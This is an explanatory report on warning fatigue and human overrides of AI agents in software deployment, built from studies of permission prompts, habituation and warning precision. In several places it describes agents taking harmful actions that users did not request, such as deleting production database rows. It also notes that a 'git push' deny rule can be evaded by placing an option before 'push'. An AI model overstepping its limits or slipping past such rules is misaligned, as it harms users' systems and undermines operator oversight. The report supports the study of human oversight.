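# Warning fatigue and human overrides of AI agents in software operations

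## Agent warnings in software deployment and what counts as an override

Warning fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings that comes from receiving many of them. Engineers who run software know it from monitoring systems, which send an alert whenever a measurement, such as the share of failed requests, crosses a limit. AI agents now issue warnings too. An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that reads code and logs, runs commands, and proposes or makes changes. Companies now use agents to review changes before release, run commands on their infrastructure, and advise people handling outages. An override happens when an agent warns that a planned action is risky, or recommends against it, and the person in charge goes ahead anyway.

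That person is the operator, often the developer who wrote the change and sometimes an engineer on call at night. Deployment means putting a change to software or infrastructure into use, and production is the live system that real users depend on.

### Where agent messages appear on the way to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to delete the fax number column, which nobody has filled in for years, from the customer table. The change will go through roughly the process that *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes. Colleagues review it, automated tests run, and a staged rollout releases it to a small share of users or machines before the rest. Engineers then watch the logs so that they can undo the change quickly. Many companies also try changes first in a staging environment, which is a copy of production, usually a partial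 one.

An agent can give advice before any code is written. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal. According to Anthropic's documentation, it normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves the plan. For the fax column, the agent might propose removing all code that reads the column, waiting a week, and then deleting the column. This is advice on how to do the job well, and the developer is free to reject it.

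The developer writes the change and opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to merge it into the shared code. On GitHub, where many companies store and review their code, the Copilot agent can review the request too. Here it might warn in a comment that the invoicing program still reads the fax number. By default, Copilot's review does not count toward the approvals required for a merge, and people can reply to its comments, resolve them or hide them. GitHub notes that Copilot does not see the replies and may repeat a comment in a later review even after someone has resolved it. Each review now also includes Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward a merge and can restrict it to certain files.

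Some companies score the risk of a code change between review and release. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) uses a language model, trained further on past changes, to predict whether a change could cause an outage. The model outputs a single 0 or 1, and the researchers combine the scores it assigns to those two outputs into one measure of risk. A separate policy compares that measure with a threshold to decide whether to warn, require more review or block the change. The threshold matters a great deal. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested a simple statistical model at Meta that caught 18.7% of the changes behind serious incidents when it held back the riskiest 5% of all changes. Holding back half of all changes raised that figure to 84.6%, but it also stopped a great many developers whose changes were harmless.

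A risk score can also be used to relax a block on deployments. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, freezes all deployments during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes letting low-risk changes through and sending risky ones to a person, though the team had not yet tried this during a live event.

An agent may have to ask permission before it runs a command. In Anthropic's example of a permission prompt, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests. The prompt shows the command, a short description and the line "This command requires approval", and offers several ways to approve and one to refuse. Nothing in it indicates that the tests are dangerous.

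Suppose the column is deleted and invoices fail an hour later. An agent can now recommend a fix. The Ops Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes an exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps to reverse it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". In June, AWS (2026) extended the agent to check changes for production risks before release.

### What the operator must do to continue

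These messages can look much alike on a screen, but they differ in what it takes to go ahead. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing infrastructure through code, built this difference into Sentinel, its system for checking planned changes against a company's rules. *Enforcement Levels* describes Sentinel's three settings. If a change breaks an advisory rule, the user gets a warning and the work continues. A soft-mandatory rule stops the work until someone explicitly overrides it, which leaves a record of who did so. A hard-mandatory rule stops the work unless someone removes the rule.

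HashiCorp separates a rule from its enforcement level. A rule against deploying outside business hours has the same wording at all three levels, and whoever installs it decides whether breaking it only produces a message or stops the deployment. HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results* explains that an override in its hosted service applies only to the current run, so the next run goes through the same check.

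| Message | Example from the fax column | What the operator must do to continue | Is going ahead an override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Remove the code first, the column later" | Nothing | Yes, if the operator acts against the recommendation |
| Agent warning | "The invoicing program still reads this column" | Nothing, or confirm explicitly | Yes |
| Permission prompt | "Run the test suite?" | Answer yes | No, unless the prompt also carries a warning |
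| Hard block | The system refuses to delete columns in production | Change the action, or have the rule removed | Only by removing the rule |

A hard block stops an action outright, so the operator cannot simply click past it. It covers only what its writer thought to describe. In Claude Code, a deny rule takes precedence over any rule that allows the same command, and the surrounding program enforces it whatever the model outputs. But a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not catch the same command with an option placed before "push". Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary.

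### Why approving a routine prompt is not an override

An operator overrides an agent by acting against its advice, so approving an agent's request to run the tests is not an override. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this figure does not measure how often people override warnings. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. Users also do not agree to everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

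Routine prompts still bear on overrides, because a long run of them can weaken attention to the real warning that follows.

Some prompts do carry a warning. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the usual starting mode, a second model checks actions in the operator's place and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the operator for approval. Approving the action at that point is an override if the prompt makes the risk plain. If the agent proposes a harmful command without a warning, an operator who approves it is accepting the agent's mistake, not overriding a warning. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

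### Four outcomes, and the case of silence

A warning can be right or wrong, and the operator can heed or override it. An invented example from the online shop can illustrate each of the four combinations.

An agent warns that a new setting would let the web servers open more connections than the database accepts. The operator lowers the number before deploying, which prevents an outage, but the agent may get no credit because a prevented outage leaves little trace. On a Friday, the agent warns that the security certificate in a release expires the next day. The operator makes a mistaken override by deploying anyway to get the release out before the weekend, and on Saturday customers' browsers block the online shop.

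Heeding a wrong warning can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent that has read an outdated test file warns that a tax correction will break the invoices. The operator holds the correction back for two days, and the shop keeps charging customers the old rate. The warning was a false alarm, meaning that the action would have done no harm. In another case, the agent warns that a storage folder is still in use. The operator moved the contents elsewhere last month and has checked that no program reads the folder, so the decision to override the warning and delete the folder is sound, and nothing breaks.

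A fair judgment of which of these cases has occurred depends on what the operator and the agent could have known at the time, not on what happened afterwards. If an operator deploys a faulty change on a quiet night and no customer notices, the warning about the fault was still right. Similarly, an override does not become a mistake because a disk fails an hour later for unrelated reasons.

In another case, the agent gives no warning. It reviews a change without objecting, and the operator assumes the change is safe. The agent may have looked and found nothing, but it may also have missed the latest version or been unable to see the relevant part of production. According to GitHub, for example, Copilot does not review later additions to a pull request unless someone asks it to or has set automatic reviews to include them. In *A tale of two incident responses*, an engineer at the monitoring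 company Grafana Labs describes a similar surprise, when an AI-written database query that had worked in staging and passed both automated tests and a thorough review broke the production database.

Ordinary monitoring has the same gap. In NeuBird's *2026 State of Production Reliability and AI Adoption* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 operations professionals, 78% reported at least one incident in which no alert fired and customers noticed first. NeuBird sells an agent for handling incidents, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

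Meta's automated reviewer shows one way to avoid relying on silence. According to Adams and colleagues, it accepts a change without human review only if it can match every part of the change to a list of safe types, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk rules out automatic acceptance.

### How far agents have taken over alerts and incidents

Monitoring produces more alerts than people can use. In a survey that Carrier Management (2026) reported in April, 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% of respondents said fewer than 30% of alerts required action. Companies are therefore keen to hand over the sorting, and the team behind Kiro, an AWS coding tool, has given it to an AI agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning.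 Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read this brief and decided what to do. Of the agent's calls to other tools, 96.9% only read information and change nothing.

Other companies let agents go further. At LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, three agents take an alert to a proposed code fix without routine human involvement, according to the company's *Stories from the Factory Floor*. By March 2026, Microsoft counted more than 1,300 of its Azure SRE Agents working in its own services and over 35,000 incidents mitigated, though that total does not separate the fixes a person approved from those the agents made alone. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird launched a product in December that puts an agent in charge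 of the whole response and calls in people when it needs their judgment. All these accounts come from companies that build or sell the agents, so they are good evidence that such systems are in use but weaker evidence of how well they work.

Meta has gone furthest in automating code review before release. By May 2026, its system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them into the shared code, while sending riskier ones to people. Adams and colleagues found that the merged changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes that look safe, so much of that gap would exist no matter who reviewed them.

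A person usually still decides whether to act on production systems. For these systems and critical infrastructure, Microsoft recommends its Review mode, in which the agent proposes actions and a person approves or denies them. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, cautions that language models are superb at reading logs but still confuse correlation with cause. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs would give agents read-only access during incidents. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Long argues that any ability to make changes that is powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

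Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, wants agents to respond to incidents first and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. But Hochstein worries about incidents in which the agent fails to detect that it is stuck and tries one repair after another. The people who eventually step in then have to untangle both the original fault and the agent's repairs.

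## How repeated prompts and warnings lose the operator's attention

A developer who works with an agent for an afternoon may answer the same approval prompt a hundred times, nearly always for a harmless command. Suppose the developer at the online shop approves forty requests to list files and run tests, then approves a forty-first that would empty the folder that holds the invoices. The most likely cause is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal that has no consequences, though tiredness or well-founded trust in the agent could also explain the approval.

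### How habituation works

When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a rough model of it. When a warning appears again, the brain automatically compares it with this model before the person decides whether to read it. If the two match, the response weakens and the person relies on the memory of earlier warnings. Each repetition makes the model more stable. During a break the model fades, so some of the response returns. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it attracts attention again. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested this account on computer users in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

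A coding agent's permission prompts are vulnerable to this process because they share one frame and differ only in a few lines of text. A prompt for a dangerous command therefore looks almost the same as the prompts before it. In the appendices to their paper, Vance and colleagues argue that people in this state are not merely disregarding a warning and may not even notice that it is new.

Habituation also differs from habit, which is a learned action that follows a cue, such as clicking "approve" as soon as the box opens. Habituation acts earlier, affecting whether the person looks at the prompt properly at all, and the person doesn't know it is happening. A long run of prompts probably produces both.

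The word "fatigue" in warning fatigue can mislead, since a well-rested person habituates too. A single careless-looking approval does not reveal its cause, but the possible causes predict different things:

| Cause | What has changed | If the prompt looks different | After a night's rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to this familiar signal | Attention returns | Attention partly returns |
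| Tiredness | The capacity to attend to anything | Attention stays low | Attention largely returns |
| Justified trust | The evidence that such requests are safe | The evidence is the same, so little changes | Nothing changes |

When an operator's trust in an agent is justified, the operator can say which actions it covers. A developer who has watched an agent run the tests correctly two hundred times has good reason to stop checking that command, but those runs don't justify letting deletions go unchecked.

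### Security warnings in a brain scanner and on a phone

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains as they viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second viewing of a warning and kept falling with further viewings. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance. People habituated to it substantially less than to a conventional warning, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

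That work left open what happens overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and each appeared four times a day. Another twenty appeared equally often but changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, or a jiggling or zooming animation. The rest were ordinary software screens, twenty of which were new every day. The new screens helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired person responds less even to images they have never seen.

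Brain activity and eye movements both showed habituation, within each session and over the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The changing warnings held attention better. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss. The eye-tracking data suggested that this recovery shrank as the week went on, though the brain scans did not confirm it.

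Throughout the week, the participants rated 99.8% of the images, even as they looked at them less. An operator's steady answers are therefore poor evidence that the operator is reading the prompts.

Viewing warnings in a scanner is unusual, and 260 images a day is far more than most people see, so the same researchers ran a second experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they had passed a quiz on the list. If they rejected an app, they had to find another. The students saw fewer than five of these permission warnings a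 day on average, and about a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings changed appearance each time, using 16 variants.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have learned this and discounted the warnings. That could explain some of the fall that both groups shared, but it cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between them at the end, because both had the same harmless experience. The students still cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones.

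### A dangerous command among routine prompts

If five warnings a day can reduce people's attention to them in three weeks, a coding agent's prompts should do so much faster. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts.

In August, the company reported a controlled test of how well people catch a dangerous permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

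Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic then gave the same 1,053 commands to the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. Neither blocked the remaining 110.

Testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

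The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation but also with tiredness, and this study had no equivalent of the scanner experiment's new screens to distinguish the two. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see the command or how many testers the 5% is based on. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the fall is due to differences between testers.

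More surprisingly, five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command early on, before they had seen a long run of prompts. Some of them had probably become habituated to such prompts in earlier work. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment that found something similar after only brief exposure. People clicked through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and just 14% noticed immediately when the message changed.

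But the testers also had less reason to care than an engineer at work. The code was not theirs, and a destructive command in a throwaway environment may destroy nothing of value. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might therefore have caught more in their own production systems. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the automated check that did so well. The 13.6% suggests that prompts can fail very badly, but it shouldn't be taken as the rate at which working engineers catch dangerous commands.

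Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. A language model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode. Still, people working on their own projects did approve seriously harmful actions.

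### When people stop the prompts altogether

People who tire of the prompts can also switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts therefore leaves out the many actions that nobody reviewed. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. The share of refusals has roughly halved since then, but both the agent and its users have changed, so fading attention is only one possible reason.

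*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading such prompts closely doesn't help, and people who learn this have a sensible reason to stop.

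Showing people fewer prompts does not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the second group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

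Yan compared complete designs, so the study cannot show which difference between them mattered. Eighteen prompts may also be too few for much habituation to develop. Still, the result shows that people approve things they never asked for even when prompts are few and in plain language.

### From routine prompts to explicit warnings

The dangerous command in Anthropic's study came without a warning, so approving it was not an override. Most research on how people supervise agents has the same limit, because it measures how people approve prompts or code. Few studies directly measure what people do when an agent repeatedly and explicitly warns them. The best evidence on repeated explicit warnings still comes from ordinary security warnings like those in the app store.

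That evidence gives some reason to expect inattention to spread from prompts to warnings. Psychologists call it generalization when a person who has habituated to one signal also responds less to another. In a 2012 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarize, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. In a 2009 study, people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

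An agent can write each warning for the situation at hand, which a standard dialog box cannot do. It can name the invoicing program and the column it reads, for example, but it is doubtful that new wording alone will hold the operator's attention. In the app store experiment, the list of permissions changed from app to app for every student, but the rejection rate still fell to 55% among students whose warnings kept the same look. An operator may likewise never read an agent's warning if it appears in the same box the agent uses to ask about running tests.

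Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that users who approve prompts without much scrutiny have not stopped judging the agent altogether. Plans appear less often than prompts, but they also come at a natural pause and contain more to disagree with, so the difference in rejection rates is not enough to determine how much of the extra scrutiny comes from rarity.

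### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Attention can also fade later, when people review code that an agent has submitted. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as Copilot, Devin and Codex. Their 11,429 reviews come from public GitHub projects in 2025, when agents were far weaker than they are today.

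Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Yet the median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Between the same halves, approval rose by a smaller amount, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%.

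Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, in which case their trust was justified. They may have had a growing backlog, so requests waited longer but were eventually approved. Or they may have habituated and inspected the code less. Yu and colleagues favor habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. They think a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly.

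More approvals and fewer comments are weak evidence that reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Better code would have the same effect, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, but this could happen even if everyone read every line.

Other checks make some explanations less likely but do not settle the question. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier work is not an obvious explanation. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. But improving agents would also produce that difference. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which is better evidence against improvement because a new version of an agent reaches novices and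 veterans on the same day. Even so, experienced users may learn to give an agent clearer instructions and smaller tasks, which would make its code better.

Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality directly. If approved changes had caused more faults as reviewers gained experience, that would have been strong evidence of habituation, but if faults had stayed rare, the lighter reviews might have been a sensible use of time.

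### What developers report about their own attention

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how often the developers approved each of seven types of action without close review, from using the internet to reading passwords and other secrets. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

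One reason may be that code is easier to check than a permission prompt. A reviewer can see the changed lines and return to them later. A prompt interrupts other work, and the operator has to predict what the action will do. Some effects of an action, such as deleting a file outside the project, never appear in the code.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to account for this because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, also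 reported more of these approvals than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

People described these habits in a survey. Approving a command without close review is not necessarily a mistake, since many commands are familiar and harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test whether attention falls as prompts accumulate, but they list it as a hypothesis for future research.

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about change over time, and 33.6% of their respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests. The true share is probably higher, because people don't notice this happening to them. Of the respondents, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, while 47.7% believed they read them carefully. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

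In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This strategy saves attention for the requests that could do damage, but it works only if people notice that a request is a deletion, for example, before they decide how closely to read it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have failed at this step, approving the dangerous command without distinguishing it from the rest.

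### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Usage data suggests that experienced users may supervise agents differently rather than less. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the next pause.

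Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work, watching what it does, and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the technology news site The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, wrote that such users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the rise in interruptions, which was four percentage points from a low base. Part of the rise may also come from the switch itself, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead.

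For an operator of production systems, the reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In Anthropic's sample, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

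Watching an agent seems to work best for catching slow errors. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rebuilding the wrong page and lose little, but a command that deletes a customer table can finish before anyone has read it.

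## False alarms and when a warning deserves to be heeded

Operators lose little when they stop reading an agent's warnings if nearly all of them are wrong. How much they lose depends on the warnings' precision, the share that point to a real fault. Even a good agent can have low precision, because most deployments are sound and any of these can trigger a false alarm.

### Why rare faults make most warnings false

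Let b be the share of deployments that are faulty, h the share of faulty deployments that the agent flags, and f the share of sound deployments that it flags. Out of all deployments, the agent rightly flags a share of b × h and wrongly flags a share of (1 − b) × f. The precision is therefore:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the online shop makes 1,000 deployments and 2% of them are faulty. The agent flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It then gives 18 true warnings about the 20 faulty deployments and 98 false warnings about the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct, a precision of 15.5%, although the agent judged 900 of the 1,000 deployments correctly. The absence of a warning is much more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged deployments are faulty.

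Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | True warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| The agent flags every faulty deployment | 20 | 98 | 16.9% |
| The agent flags 1% of sound deployments, not 10% | 18 | about 10 | 64.7% |
| 10% of deployments are faulty, not 2% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% of deployments are faulty, not 2% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

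Catching the last two faults hardly improves precision, while flagging fewer sound deployments improves it a great deal. In the last row, the developers halve their own error rate and the agent's precision falls by almost half, even though the agent works exactly as before. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, demonstrated this effect in an experiment on controlling an industrial process. Better operators let fewer faults arise, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false. A team that improves its tests may therefore wrongly conclude that its agent has got worse.

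Makers and users of a detector can therefore disagree about how good it is. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes an imaginary airport scanner that finds 90% of explosives and raises an alarm for only 5% of harmless items. Its developers are pleased, but if 1% of items contain explosives, only 15% of the alarms the operator sees are true. Operators may then disable the system. In 2006, after a false alarm, air traffic controllers in Los Angeles turned off the sound of a radar warning system. Two days later, a plane taking off narrowly missed a jet.

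The 90% and 10% in the example are invented, and they are more favorable than the results Abreu and colleagues got when they tested a simple statistical model at Meta. When that model held back only the riskiest 5% of changes, a held-back change was 3.7 times as likely as an average one to cause a serious incident. When it held back half of all changes, it caught more faults, but that figure fell to 1.7, which means its precision fell by more than half.

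### When stopping is worth the cost

A precision of 15.5% does not mean that the operator should ignore the warnings. Suppose that stopping a deployment costs C, which includes the delay and the engineers' time, and that a fault would cause a loss of L. An operator who stops pays C whether or not the warning is right. An operator who continues pays nothing if it is wrong and L if it is right, which comes to precision × L on average. Stopping is therefore the better choice when:

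precision × L > C

In the example, heeding all 116 warnings costs 116 × C and avoids 18 × L, so L must be more than about 6.4 times C for heeding them to be worthwhile. If a postponed deployment costs the shop $500, the operator should heed a typical warning when the fault would cost more than about $3,200. Failed invoices would probably cost that much, but a misplaced button would not.

This rule holds only if stopping prevents the loss. An operator might stop, find nothing wrong and deploy the same faulty change the next day, or the fault might already be in production. If stopping prevents only half of the loss on average, L must be almost 13 times C. The delay may also cause harm, for example when the change repairs a security hole, and C should include that harm.

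The precision used in the rule should also come from warnings similar to the one on the screen. An agent's average precision across all deployments combines warnings about database deletions with warnings about corrections to help pages. If deletions are faulty more often, a warning about a deletion deserves more attention than the average suggests.

An operator can often check a warning before deciding whether to stop. Suppose a check costs $50 and reliably shows whether the warning is right. The operator pays $50 every time and the $500 for stopping only when the fault is real, for an average total of about $128 per warning. Checking is better than continuing if the fault would cost more than about $820. A cheap check therefore makes many warnings worth acting on even when they would not justify stopping immediately.

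The calculation so far treats each warning separately, but a false alarm today may reduce the response to a true warning next month. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the same kind of calculation for weather forecasts. In their version, the share of people who comply depends on the false alarm rate, which in turn depends on how likely bad weather must be before the forecaster issues a warning. Someone who sets the threshold for an agent's warnings has the same problem. A lower threshold flags more faults, but operators will act on fewer of them if the extra false alarms lead them to stop responding.

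### Alerts in security and operations teams

Security alerts are among the least precise anywhere. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent measurement from one large organization in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

Even a rate this low can justify some effort when a missed attack would be expensive. Ndichu and colleagues also cite IBM's 2024 estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average. If every alert linked to an attack would otherwise have led to an average breach, the expected loss per alert would be $488, which is more than a quick look would cost. The true figure must be lower, because one attack can trigger many alerts and many attacks fail. A team may also not have enough people to look at every alert.

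Under this load, analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim the list by severity or rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that these habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. Each habit reduces the work but also removes some true alerts along with the false ones.

Alerts about failing software seem to be more useful. Most respondents in the Carrier Management survey put the share that required action below 30%, which is low but probably still far above one in 10,000. But the two figures measure different things. An alert about a full disk can be correct and still need no action because a program clears the disk every night. An alert with no link to an attack may likewise have correctly reported a breach of company policy. Neither figure gives the precision of an AI agent's warnings about deployments. To measure that, someone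 would have to check afterwards how many of the flagged changes were faulty.

### What a second warning adds

An operator who hears the same concern twice may feel more certain that it is right. Whether that added certainty is justified depends on where the second warning came from.

Suppose a second agent examines the 116 deployments that the first one flagged. It also flags 90% of faulty deployments and 10% of sound ones, and its evidence is independent, so it is no more likely than usual to flag a sound deployment that the first agent flagged. On average, it flags 16.2 of the 18 faulty deployments and 9.8 of the 98 sound ones. About 62% of the 26 deployments with two warnings are therefore faulty, and stopping one is worthwhile if the loss from a fault would be more than about 1.6 times the cost of stopping. With a third independent warning, the chance of a fault rises to about 94%. If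 the second agent finds nothing wrong, the chance falls back to 2%, the same as before the first warning.

Now suppose the first agent just repeats each warning. All 116 deployments receive a second message, 18 of them are still faulty, and the precision remains 15.5%.

Many real cases lie in between. Two agents may read the same outdated test file and make the same mistake. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both agents flag 49 sound deployments along with the 16.2 faulty ones, so a deployment they both flag is faulty only 25% of the time.

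Cazares's airport example depends on the same condition. A second, more expensive scanner examines the 590 items that the first one flagged and raises the precision from 15% to 81%, because it wrongly flags only 4% of the harmless items among them. A second scanner that responded to the same misleading shapes as the first would add cost but very little information.

An operator often cannot tell whether a repeated warning adds evidence or only restates an earlier one. A language model can word the same concern differently each time, so new wording does not imply new evidence. Warnings from two agents with different names may not be independent either, because both agents may run on the same model, or one may have read the other's comment before writing its own. A Copilot comment that reappears after someone has resolved it is obviously a repeat, but a reworded comment from a second tool would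 be harder to recognize as one.

The same agent can also provide new evidence. Suppose it finds the fax column's name in the invoicing program's code and warns that the program reads that column. If it then searches the production logs and finds that the program read the column an hour ago, its second warning deserves much more weight than the first. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested something similar with four language models. A model first chose searches to run on a web server's logs, then summarized the results and judged whether an alert was real. The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with this procedure than without it. The test used a single invented alert and log data from two half-hour periods, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. But it supports the idea that an operator should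 count pieces of evidence rather than messages or agents.

### Experiments on how people respond to false alarms

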